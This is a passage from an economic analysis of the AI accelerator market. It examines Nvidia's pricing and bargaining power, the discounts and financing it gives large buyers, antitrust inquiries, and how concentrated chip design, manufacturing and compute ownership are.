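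Andrea Shepard's *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (1987) applies similar reasoning to quality, including prompt delivery, which is hard to guarantee in a contract. A sole supplier can start delivering late once its customers depend on it, but two suppliers have to compete on delivery. This fits Intel veterans' recollection that many buyers cared more about availability than price.

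Nvidia has had little reason to license its accelerators, because buyers adopted them anyway. Researchers first used CUDA on ordinary graphics cards, which were a small expense. By the time companies were spending billions, they had already written their software for CUDA and were waiting for chips. A licence would have given away profit without winning many orders. It would also have added few chips, since the licensee would have needed the same factories and memory. The alternatives to Nvidia exist because rivals and buyers paid to develop them, and Nvidia has made no comparable commitment on price.

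### A bargaining example

This example uses the same chip but leaves out the software work. The chip is worth $60,000 to the buyer and costs Nvidia $10,000 to make, so a sale creates a gain of $50,000. If Nvidia and the buyer split the gain evenly, the price is $35,000 and each gains $25,000.

Suppose the buyer could instead use a rival's chip and be $20,000 better off than with no chip. It won't accept less than that from Nvidia, which leaves $30,000 of the gain to split. The buyer gets $20,000 plus half of the $30,000, or $35,000, and the price falls to $25,000. The buyer saves $10,000 on every Nvidia chip without buying any from the rival.

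The $20,000 has to allow for the cost of moving the software and any delay. The rival must also have chips to deliver. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst who thinks a shortage of TPUs has forced even Google to buy Nvidia GPUs in large quantities. Nvidia must also believe that the buyer could switch. OpenAI made this more believable in 2026 when, as Parekh reports, it advertised for an engineer to lead work on optimising its frontier models for training and inference on TPUs.

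Nvidia may have an alternative too, which is to sell the chip to another customer. The same rule then gives

price = (V + C − A + S) / 2

where V is the chip's value to the buyer, C its production cost, A the buyer's gain from the rival's chip, and S the profit Nvidia expects from selling its chip elsewhere.

| Situation | A | S | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has an alternative | $0 | $0 | $35,000 |
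| The buyer can use a rival's chip | $20,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia could also sell half the chips elsewhere at $35,000 | $20,000 | $12,500 | $31,250 |
| Nvidia could sell all of them elsewhere at $35,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $37,500 |

In the last row, Nvidia loses nothing if the buyer leaves, so it has no reason to accept less than $35,000. The price is slightly higher than that because the other customers are worth more to Nvidia than the rival's chip is to the buyer.

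Nvidia's recent sales suggest that if a hyperscaler had turned down some of its chips, other customers would probably have taken many of them. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $47.5 billion of data-centre products to customers other than hyperscalers, 195% more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer. Sales to these customers rose by about $31 billion, compared with about $25 billion for hyperscalers.

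A very large buyer still has some leverage during a shortage. If OpenAI moved its software to TPUs, Nvidia could replace this year's lost sales, but OpenAI could switch suppliers much more easily once chips were plentiful. Nvidia may therefore offer OpenAI something now to prevent the move.

### What Nvidia's margins show

In the bargaining example, Nvidia's gross margin is 71% at a price of $35,000 and 60% at $25,000. Even if only half the chips sold at the lower price, the overall margin would fall to 67%. A discount of this size for the hyperscalers should therefore be visible in Nvidia's accounts, unless higher prices for other customers or lower production costs offset it.

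| Period | Nvidia's gross margin |
|---|---|
| Year to January 2023 | 56.9% |
| Year to January 2024 | 72.7% |
| Year to January 2025 | 75.0% |
| Year to January 2026 | 71.1% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 75.0% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% |
| Quarter to January 2027 (forecast) | 71–72% |

Nvidia's margin was low in the year to January 2023 partly because the company wrote off unsold stock. In the year to January 2026, a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell to China lowered the margin by about two percentage points. Without that charge, the margin would have stayed between about 73% and 75% since the year to January 2024, while Google and Amazon installed millions of their own chips and AMD's accelerator sales grew from almost nothing to billions of dollars.

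The figure is good evidence against a large, general price cut. It doesn't show that alternatives had no effect, because Nvidia might have charged even more without them. It also covers networking equipment and gaming graphics cards, so a discount on one product might not show up in it.

Nvidia forecast that its margin would fall from 74.8% to 71.5% in the quarter to January 2027. Competition may be starting to lower its prices, but a new product is at least as likely an explanation. The fall would mean a price drop of about 12% if production costs stayed the same, or a 13% rise in costs if prices stayed the same. Nvidia had just begun shipping Vera Rubin. Its margin also fell, then recovered, after it introduced Blackwell, which was more complex and expensive to make.

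AMD's gross margin was 52% in the third quarter of 2025, much lower than the 73.4% Nvidia reported for the closest matching quarter. At those margins, a product that costs $10,000 to make sells for about $21,000 at AMD and $38,000 at Nvidia. AMD's figure includes CPUs and other products, but the company had told investors that its accelerators earned slightly less than its average. Customers can therefore already buy an accelerator at a much lower markup, and Nvidia hasn't had to match it.

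### Discounts for hyperscalers

SemiAnalysis has reported that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for Hopper and Blackwell servers than neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs. Epoch AI relies on this estimate in its count of who owns AI chips. If hyperscalers account for half of Nvidia's sales, the discount gives them 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than the average customer.

Hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion on Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026. If they got the same discount on all of it, they saved between $3.2 billion and $6.7 billion that quarter. Those savings would pay for several in-house chip designs at $1 billion each, so even a small discount could make an alternative worth developing.

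However, the discount may have nothing to do with alternatives to Nvidia. Hyperscalers buy in large volumes, pay reliably and design much of their own server equipment, all of which would normally get them a lower price. A better test would compare Google, which has the strongest chip of its own, with a hyperscaler that has none, such as Oracle, but neither company publishes what it pays Nvidia.

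Comparing hyperscalers with neoclouds could also miss part of the benefit. If competition from TPUs lowered Nvidia's prices for everyone, neoclouds would benefit too, and the gap between what the two groups pay wouldn't change. Nvidia's stable gross margin makes a large saving of this kind unlikely.

### Did TPUs save OpenAI 30%?

In a November 2025 article on Google's seventh TPU generation, SemiAnalysis claimed that OpenAI had cut its Nvidia costs by about 30% before installing any TPUs. SemiAnalysis counted an investment that Nvidia planned to make in OpenAI as a rebate on the chips, and didn't mean that Nvidia had lowered its prices by 30%.

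A letter of intent from September 2025 set out the plan. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, which works out at $10 billion a gigawatt. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said that Nvidia's share of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre was about $35 billion. The investment would equal about 29% of that share.

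The order of events supports the idea that TPUs helped OpenAI get this offer. According to Parekh, OpenAI began renting TPUs through Google's cloud in 2025, Nvidia responded quickly and then made a new deal with OpenAI, and OpenAI said it had no current plans to use TPUs. But OpenAI also needed a lot of money that year, and Nvidia might have invested anyway.

The larger problem is that Nvidia was going to get shares for its money. The discount is only the part it overpaid:

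discount = (money invested − value of the shares received) / amount spent on chips

If Nvidia pays $10 billion for OpenAI shares worth $10 billion, OpenAI gets no discount. If the shares are worth only $7 billion, the discount is $3 billion, or about 9% of $35 billion. It reaches 29% only if the shares are worthless. The full value of AMD's warrants is a discount, because AMD gets no shares in return.

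The plan also didn't go ahead in its original form. In February 2026 Nvidia instead put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round. SoftBank, which doesn't sell accelerators to OpenAI, invested the same amount in that round, which suggests that Nvidia paid roughly the market price for its shares. In August, Huang wrote that OpenAI had committed to spend about $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. Even if the $30 billion had been a gift, it would have amounted to a discount of only 5% on those servers.

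An investment at a fair price can still help a customer that couldn't easily raise the money elsewhere. OpenAI may have been in that position in 2025. Meta had no such difficulty in 2026, when investors wanted far more of its shares than it was selling, so Nvidia's $3 billion investment in Meta probably contains no discount.

### Guarantees for an Ohio data centre

Nvidia's help with OpenAI's borrowing could be worth more than its purchase of shares. Parekh reports that in August 2026 Nvidia agreed to provide more than $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data centre project in Ohio, which will use only Nvidia's chips. In credit support, a stronger company usually promises to cover some of a weaker company's payments if the borrower can't make them. Lenders then charge less interest or make loans they would otherwise refuse.

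If Nvidia's backing lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of OpenAI's debt by two percentage points, OpenAI would save $2 billion a year, or $10 billion over five years. This would be a real discount, less any fee OpenAI paid for the guarantee. OpenAI would save this money because Nvidia took on risk, and Nvidia would have to spend money only if OpenAI couldn't make its debt payments.

Guarantees and investments don't directly reduce Nvidia's gross margin. A 10% price cut would have lowered that margin from about 75% to 72% in the latest quarter, and other customers might have demanded the same discount. Nvidia can limit a guarantee or investment to one customer and, as in Ohio, tie it to a site that uses only Nvidia accelerators. It could therefore be giving a few large customers substantial help even though its margin has stayed steady.

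### Rental prices

Many AI companies rent chips, so they care more about the hourly rate than the purchase price. Renting an H100 cost several dollars an hour in 2023, when few were available, and often about $2 in 2025. In June 2025 Amazon cut the on-demand price of its H100 servers by 44%.

Epoch AI assumed round rental prices for 2025 of $2 an hour for an H100 or H200 and $3 for a Blackwell chip, and tested them on the cloud company CoreWeave. With 80% of CoreWeave's chips in use at any time, Epoch AI calculated revenue of $4.93 billion for the year, close to the $5.1 billion the company reported. The prices were therefore about right on average for CoreWeave, although an error in the number of chips or their use could have cancelled out an error in the prices.

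Rents can fall without Nvidia charging less. The cloud company sets the rent after buying the chip, and rents fall when more companies have chips to rent out or a newer model becomes available. At the rates Epoch AI assumed, a Blackwell B200 costs 1.5 times as much per hour as an H100 but can do about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic at peak speed. The same amount of arithmetic therefore costs about a third less on a B200, without any cut in the price of an H100.

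Rents can also rise again. Anthropic could use four kinds of chip, but it still bought expensive short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, evidently because its suppliers couldn't provide enough capacity at short notice.

### Nvidia's other responses

Nvidia has also tried to make the alternatives less attractive. In 2024 it said it would introduce a new generation of data-centre products every year instead of roughly every two years. Blackwell reached customers in late 2024, an improved version followed in 2025, and Vera Rubin followed in 2026. In-house chips take two to three years to develop, so their designers have to plan to compete with an Nvidia product that doesn't exist yet.

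When chips improve faster, buyers get more computing for each dollar even if prices stay the same. Some of the gain from competition may therefore come as faster improvement rather than lower prices. It is impossible to say how much, because Nvidia would have improved its chips anyway to persuade customers to replace old ones.

Nvidia has also opened its fast links between chips to other companies. Its NVLink Fusion programme, announced in May 2025, lets customers use the links to connect CPUs or accelerators of their own design. In December 2025, Amazon said Trainium4 would support them. This makes it easier to use a mixture of chips, and Nvidia can sell some equipment even when the customer doesn't buy its GPUs. The programme is only a partial version of the old second-source licence, because no other company gets the GPU's design or can sell copies of it.

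In December 2025 Nvidia itself licensed the technology of Groq, which designed chips for fast inference, and hired several Groq executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) gives the Groq deal's value as $20 billion, while *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) gives it as $17 billion. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still sell its technology to others, but it has lost many of the people who would have developed that technology. The deal therefore probably weakened a competitor, unlike Intel's licences in the 1980s, which created competitors.

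Nvidia also finances neoclouds that buy its chips. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) describes these arrangements as a possible reason for an antitrust lawsuit. The financing also affects the hyperscalers' bargaining position, because a neocloud with enough money for a large cluster can buy chips that a hyperscaler turns down, which raises S in the formula above.

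### Does Nvidia penalise buyers who use rivals?

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that officials at the US Justice Department were concerned that Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who didn't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia replied that it "wins on merit" and that customers could choose whatever was best for them. It also denied a report that it had received a subpoena.

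Ross had made a similar accusation that February, while still running Groq. He told the Wall Street Journal that potential customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to a rival. He had an interest in saying so, and customers could have had this fear even if Nvidia had never delayed an order for that reason. Huang said at the time that Nvidia tried to allocate its chips fairly.

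Even a short delay in Nvidia's deliveries could cancel out the benefit of a second supplier, without Nvidia raising its price or putting anything in a contract. Suppose a buyer needs 100,000 accelerators and saves $100 million by ordering 10,000 of them from a rival at $10,000 less each. If Nvidia delivered the other 90,000 a month late, and each would have earned $3 an hour for 80% of that month, the buyer would lose about $158 million in revenue.

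The Justice Department's investigation began under President Biden and was still open in late 2026. According to Stan, it covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. Officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The summary adds that an investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

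Tying means making customers buy one product to get another. It differs from an ordinary volume discount in that a rival with a better network switch could lose the sale just because it has no scarce GPUs to offer. Nvidia can have good technical reasons to sell complete systems, since a rack works better when one company has designed and tested all of it. Investigators need to determine whether customers could get the same GPUs on the same terms without buying the rest of the system.

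The department is also examining whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid a merger review. It has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials could seek fines but are unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal, and they would have to show that a non-exclusive licence worked like a merger. Nvidia defended the result, calling the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed", but that does little to explain why the companies chose a licence.

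Officials have also asked about Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, which Nvidia expects to complete in the first half of 2027. Developers use the site and its software with many kinds of chip. If Nvidia gave its own chips better support there, switching to a competitor would be harder. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and keep supporting other chip suppliers. In November, Seyfferth (2026), in a German article about reporting by the news site *Semafor*, counted three Justice Department proceedings that could involve Nvidia, only one of which was an antitrust investigation.

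France may reach a decision first. Investigators searched Nvidia's offices there in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a case on Nvidia itself. In a 2024 market study, the French competition authority warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA. Its chief investigator said in July 2026 that the case was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). France also chose AI's key inputs as the subject of a G7 competition summit (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*).

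China's market regulator went further, though on a narrower question, in September 2025. It announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law and the conditions China set in 2020 when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Those conditions included limits on bundling GPUs with networking equipment. Nvidia said it complied with the law. China and the United States were in trade talks at the time, so the regulator may have timed the announcement for political as well as legal reasons.

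By early December 2026 no competition authority was known to have made a final finding that Nvidia punished customers for using rival chips.

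## Has the supply of compute become less concentrated?

The supply of compute does not appear to have become noticeably less concentrated by the end of 2025. Nvidia designed about 65% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022, and its share of new chips was no lower at the end of 2025 than in early 2024. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all relied on TSMC and on the same three makers of high-bandwidth memory. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, partly because Google and Amazon kept the chips they designed.

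### Nvidia's share

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, the most detailed public count, covers accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia accounted for 65% of the total delivered by the end of 2025 and Google for 18%. Based on the quarterly figures, Amazon accounted for about 8%, AMD 6% and Huawei 3%.

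Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

65² + 18² + 8² + 6² + 3² = 4,658

A monopoly scores 10,000, and US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. A score of 4,658 is about what two companies of nearly equal size would produce. The smaller shares hardly affect the index, which would rise only to about 4,840 if a single company had designed everything that Nvidia and Google didn't. Nvidia's share alone contributes 4,225, so the index can't drop below 1,800 until that share is under about 42%, however many competitors Nvidia has.

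### Did it really fall from 100%?

Epoch AI's data overstate the decline in Nvidia's share of computing power, from 100% in 2022 to 65% later, because they cover only Nvidia at first. The estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, around the start of 2023 for Google, and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Google had been using TPUs since 2015, so Nvidia's actual share in 2022 was below 100%.

Nvidia's share of newly delivered computing power fell from 84% in the last quarter of 2023 to 62% in the first quarter of 2024, although its own deliveries rose by 27%. Almost all of the drop came from adding three designers to the count. Between Nvidia and Google alone, Nvidia's share fell from 84% to 82%.

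From 2024 onwards the data cover all five designers, so the quarters are comparable. The first three rows of this table are sums of estimates Epoch AI published in January 2026. The last row uses figures in the same unit from a chart by Voronoi.

| New computing power | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | AMD | Huawei | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 62% | 13% | 14% | 6% | 5% | 4,250 |
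| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 65% | 15% | 7% | 11% | 2% | 4,620 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 61% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 4,280 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 66% | 22% | 5% | 5% | 3% | 4,820 |

Google gained a lot of share from the other alternatives to Nvidia, but not from Nvidia itself. The figures are too rough to show more than that. Most of Epoch AI's ranges run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate, and Amazon's numbers are the least certain. The January estimates put Amazon's deliveries in the last quarter of 2025 at 388,000 H100-equivalents, while Voronoi's chart shows 221,000. With the higher number, the HHI for that quarter would be about 4,530.

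Revenue gives indirect evidence of how concentrated supply was in 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110% in the year to October. AMD's quarterly accelerator revenue rose from around $2 billion to at most $4.3 billion, so it grew at most slightly faster than Nvidia's. Google and Amazon would have had to roughly double their deliveries to keep their shares of supply.

### Chips, computing power and money

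The answer also depends on what one counts. These are three measures of the same deliveries, in the third quarter of 2025:

| Share of | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | AMD | Huawei | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 38% | 29% | 21% | 4% | 7% | 2,820 |
| Peak computing power | 61% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 4,280 |
| Spending on chips | 77% | 7% | 4% | 4% | 7% | 6,100 |

Nvidia delivered only about a third more chips than Google, but its chips were much faster on average. Nvidia's lead is even larger when measured by spending, because its customers' payments include its profit margin, while Epoch AI values TPUs at what Google pays Broadcom. By these estimates, Nvidia's customers spent about $16,600 per H100-equivalent and Google spent about $4,500. Spending therefore shows who earns the money from AI chips but overstates Nvidia's share of the hardware.

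Peak computing power is the best of the three measures for comparing supply, but it measures a chip's maximum speed rather than the work it does in practice. Epoch AI counts an MI300X as 1.32 H100s, but in SemiAnalysis's 2024 test of 8-bit matrix multiplication, it did only about 0.78 times as much work as an H100. Using that ratio would reduce AMD's MI300X total by about 40%. AMD's software has improved since, so the right adjustment for 2025 is probably smaller.

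The unit also doesn't account for memory. An H200 counts as one H100, although its larger and faster memory makes it better at inference. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. Its count leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, and including them would lower Nvidia's share slightly.

### One chipmaker and three memory makers

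None of these designers makes its own accelerators. TSMC prints the processor dies on silicon wafers about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC uses its CoWoS process to put the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the processor and the memory.

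According to Epoch AI, TSMC has about 90% of the world's production at the most advanced process generations. That share alone gives an HHI of 8,100, far higher than for chip designers. Memory has only three suppliers, so its HHI can't be lower than 3,333. Designers can't easily leave TSMC, because they lay out each chip for one manufacturer's process and would have to redo much of that work for another. A slower or less efficient process would also make the chip less competitive.

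In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Phones, PCs and network equipment used most of the other wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded it and memory became the limit. By the end of 2025 memory made up about two thirds of the cost of the components, and Nvidia was using more than three quarters of the world's HBM, up from roughly 45% in early 2024.

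Nvidia's share of finished computing power stayed about level, but its share of the scarcest component, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rose sharply. This was partly because US export controls closed the Chinese market to HBM makers, which left more for American chip designers, and partly because Nvidia's newer chips carry much more memory.

All three inputs were short in 2026. Memory makers were effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected that shortage to last through 2027. In July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September TSMC was also short of capacity on its two newest processes, 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre. Supply chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) said that Nvidia and Apple still took most of TSMC's advanced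 capacity, though Amazon had recently obtained more at 3 nanometres.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so these figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI uses those up to 2025, and the 2026 and 2028 figures come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of Taiwanese trade news.

| End of | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
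| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | about 130,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 (planned) |

Capacity has roughly doubled or better each year since 2023, but the next doubling would take two years. The number of chips will grow more slowly than the number of wafers because packages are getting larger, and doubling a package's area at least halves the number that fit on a wafer. TSMC already makes packages five times the area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once and is developing ones 9 and 14 times that area, according to *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report by 张 on the company's October investor call.

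TSMC can't add capacity quickly either, because equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026). Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow because customers kept asking for more (Yicai, 2026).

### When does another designer add chips?

The scarcest input sets the limit on how many accelerators the industry can make:

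chips = the smallest of W / w, P / p and M / m

W, P and M are the available processor wafers, packaging and memory, and w, p and m are the amounts that one chip needs. If memory is the limit, a new designer with plenty of wafers and packaging adds to the total chip supply only if it needs less memory per chip or gets memory that nobody else could have used.

AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B300 both have 288 GB of memory, and both count as about 2.5 H100s. If all the memory is already going into chips, making 100,000 MI355Xs means making 100,000 fewer B300s. This gives the buyer a second supplier without changing the world's total computing power.

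Google's seventh-generation TPU has 192 GB of memory and counts as 2.3 H100s in peak computing power. The memory in 100,000 B300s would be enough for 150,000 of these TPUs, which would raise peak computing power by 38%, from about 253,000 H100-equivalents to 350,000. The increase would help more with work that needs a lot of arithmetic than with running large models for many users, because the total memory is unchanged.

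Another designer can also increase the supply of accelerators by drawing wafers away from other products. When processor wafers were the easiest input to get, AI companies outbid phone makers for them, which moved capacity from phones to AI. This will be harder as more AI chips move to the 3-nanometre process, where AI companies will need a larger share of the total wafer supply.

New designers can also pay for new factories. According to Epoch AI, large customers have reportedly offered to finance SK Hynix's production lines and the machines that print the chips. An order from Google or AMD could therefore shift existing supply between designers this year and increase total supply two or three years later. But Nvidia can do the same, and its $390 billion of supply commitments give TSMC and the memory makers a strong reason to expand even without orders from other designers.

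Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reported that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to get a larger share of TSMC's packaging in 2027, and Nvidia a smaller one, because of demand for processors to run AI agents. This forecast is weaker evidence for second sourcing than it seems, because those processors may be mainly CPUs, in which case AMD could use much more packaging without selling more accelerators.

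### Intel and Samsung

A second factory can add to the supply of chips more directly than a second designer can. Intel's EMIB is the main alternative to CoWoS. It embeds small silicon bridges in the base of the package, only where two dies have to connect, instead of placing everything on one large silicon interposer.

Google has ordered more than 3 million TPUs from Intel for 2028, according to a story in The Information that Tom's Hardware summarised. The story relies on four unnamed sources, but the order reportedly followed several months of testing, and its size would fit Google's need for capacity. TrendForce cites reports that about 90% of Intel's EMIB packages work, though SK Hynix was still testing whether its memory runs reliably in them.

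The order probably covers packaging and not the processor dies, since packaging is what Google tested. If so, it would relieve one shortage, but Google would still need TSMC's wafers and the three companies' memory. TechSpot points out that a package designed for EMIB won't fit TSMC's process, so Google also can't move an order from one packager to the other at short notice.

Nvidia is also reportedly considering Intel's EMIB packaging for Feynman, the generation it plans for 2028. HotHardware's *Intel Foundry Challenges TSMC Dominance With Massive Google AI Chip Order* mentions an earlier report that Intel could package up to a quarter of these chips while TSMC continued to make the main processor die. Neither Nvidia nor Intel has confirmed this. If it happens, it will make packaging less concentrated but won't change the balance between Nvidia and its rivals.

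Samsung is the only company that makes both HBM and advanced processors for other companies, so in principle it could supply a whole accelerator. But its contract factories have had few of the largest AI orders. The biggest known order came in July 2025, when Tesla agreed to pay $16.5 billion for chips from Samsung's plant in Texas. These chips are for Tesla's own cars, robots and data centres, so other buyers can't use them as a second source.

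TSMC is trying to keep this business. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way and has added another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028. It is also discussing Terafab, the chip plant that Elon Musk's companies are planning. Wei said the two sides could work together, but TSMC would have to run the factory. On those terms, production would stay with TSMC even if another company owned the plant.

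### Could Google build more chips than Nvidia?

The financial firm Fubon forecast in July 2026 that Google would deploy 12 million to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs by 2028. It expected Nvidia to supply 12.4 million data-centre GPUs in 2028, up from 8.2 million in 2026. Based on these forecasts, Shilov (2026) reported in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* that Google could overtake Nvidia.

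Morgan Stanley's forecast was much lower than Fubon's, at 7 million TPUs in 2028, according to TechRepublic's *Alphabet Emerges as Nvidia’s Biggest Threat in a $900B AI-Chip Race*. Intel's 3 million would be a little under half of that, but a quarter or less of Fubon's figure. Fubon's analysts doubted that TSMC alone could make enough. Morgan Stanley's number is easier to believe because TSMC and the memory makers are already short of capacity, though it dates from before the Intel order.

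Both forecasts count chips, the measure most favourable to Google. In the third quarter of 2025, Google received three quarters as many chips as Nvidia delivered, but only a third as much peak computing power. The gap in computing power per chip may narrow because the ninth-generation TPU will have four processor dies, but Nvidia's chips are also growing. Nvidia has also sometimes counted each die in a package as a separate GPU. If Google reaches 12 million chips, it will have the largest chip programme of any single user, but it could still be well behind Nvidia in computing power.

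### Who owns the computing power?

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle owned 71% of total AI compute at the end of 2025, counting rented chips as owned by the cloud company that rents them out. Google had the most, which Epoch AI estimated at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 4 million of them from TPUs, according to a repost on longform.social.

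Google owned about 24% of all the computing power delivered. The other four shared about 47%, and none had more than Google, so the five contribute between 1,100 and 1,700 to the HHI. Smaller owners would add little. Ownership is therefore much less concentrated than design, and probably below the US threshold of 1,800. However, the largest companies' share was growing.

In-house chips explain part of that change. TPUs and Amazon's chips made up about 18% of all computing power in early 2024 and 26% at the end of 2025, and Google and Amazon owned all of them. The hyperscalers also increased their share of the other chips, mostly Nvidia GPUs, from about 55% to 61%. Of the eight-point rise in their total share, roughly three and a half points came from the growth of in-house chips and four and a half from buying a larger share of the other chips. The three-and-a-half-point estimate may be slightly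 too high, because the data leave out the chips Amazon made before 2024.

Owning chips is not the same as using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each leading developer had for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
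| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

Together the five companies used about 6.1 million. Epoch AI puts the total computing power in operation at the time at around 16 million, so the five used somewhat under 40% of it. OpenAI, the largest of them, used about 11%. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of what they used. Cloud companies had bought the chips and could decide what to do with them when a contract ended.

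### Do in-house chips weaken Nvidia or strengthen Google?

In-house chips limit Nvidia's power over the industry. At the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's AI computing power came from chips designed by Google and Amazon, and Nvidia did not control who used it. Anthropic was able to grow into one of the largest developers while relying mostly on these chips. If Nvidia had been the only supplier, it could have decided how many chips Anthropic and its competitors got.

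But very few companies need enough chips to recover the cost of designing their own. Those that succeed get computing power far more cheaply than their competitors. Google spent $4,500 per H100-equivalent, little more than a quarter of what Nvidia's customers paid. Including electricity, buildings and networks narrows the difference in total cost, but a new cloud company that has to buy GPUs still starts at a disadvantage.

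Nvidia also has a reason to sell to as many customers as possible, because it is safer with thousands of buyers than with five. Google has to weigh each TPU sale against its own need for the chips, and may be selling to a competitor. Compute ownership can therefore be fairly widespread even when one chip designer dominates, and can become more concentrated when other designers enter the market.

Evidence up to the end of 2025 fits the view that in-house chips strengthened the companies able to build them. Nvidia's share of new computing power didn't fall, while the hyperscalers' share of ownership rose. Ownership may have become less concentrated since then. Nvidia said that customers other than hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, and by the quarter to October they accounted for 44% of its data-centre revenue. Google has also begun selling TPUs to other companies.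 If ownership does spread out in 2026, it will probably be more because of Nvidia's sales than because of in-house chips.

### What smaller buyers gain

A company that wants to own a few hundred accelerators can't buy from every supplier in the overall figures. In the third quarter of 2025, Google and Amazon didn't yet sell their chips, and Huawei sold almost entirely in China. That left Nvidia and AMD, which had 92% and 8% of the remaining computing power, for an HHI of about 8,500.

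Renting gives a smaller buyer more options. It can already rent TPUs or Trainium by the hour, or rent TPUs from a joint venture between Google and the investment firm Blackstone, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. But the cost of porting its software is hard to recover if it uses only a small number of chips.

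Most smaller users seem to have stayed with Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, counts the chips that researchers mention in their papers. It projects that Nvidia's chips will make up about 91% of the total for 2026. Large developers publish little about their hardware, so the count mainly reflects universities and smaller laboratories.

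In principle, small buyers could benefit from alternatives to Nvidia without switching to them. When Google runs a job on TPUs, other buyers could have the GPUs it would otherwise have used. This depends on a plentiful supply of packaging and memory, which both chips need. If these are scarce, making TPUs uses parts that might have gone into GPUs, so there are no spare GPUs to buy.

The analyst Carmi Levy, quoted by longform.social, warns that hyperscalers can influence "pricing, terms, and availability" when customers have no alternative. For now, customers can rent Nvidia chips from neoclouds instead. A small company may benefit more from a cloud provider that competes with the hyperscalers than from another chip that only the hyperscalers can provide.

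### What it means for AI governance

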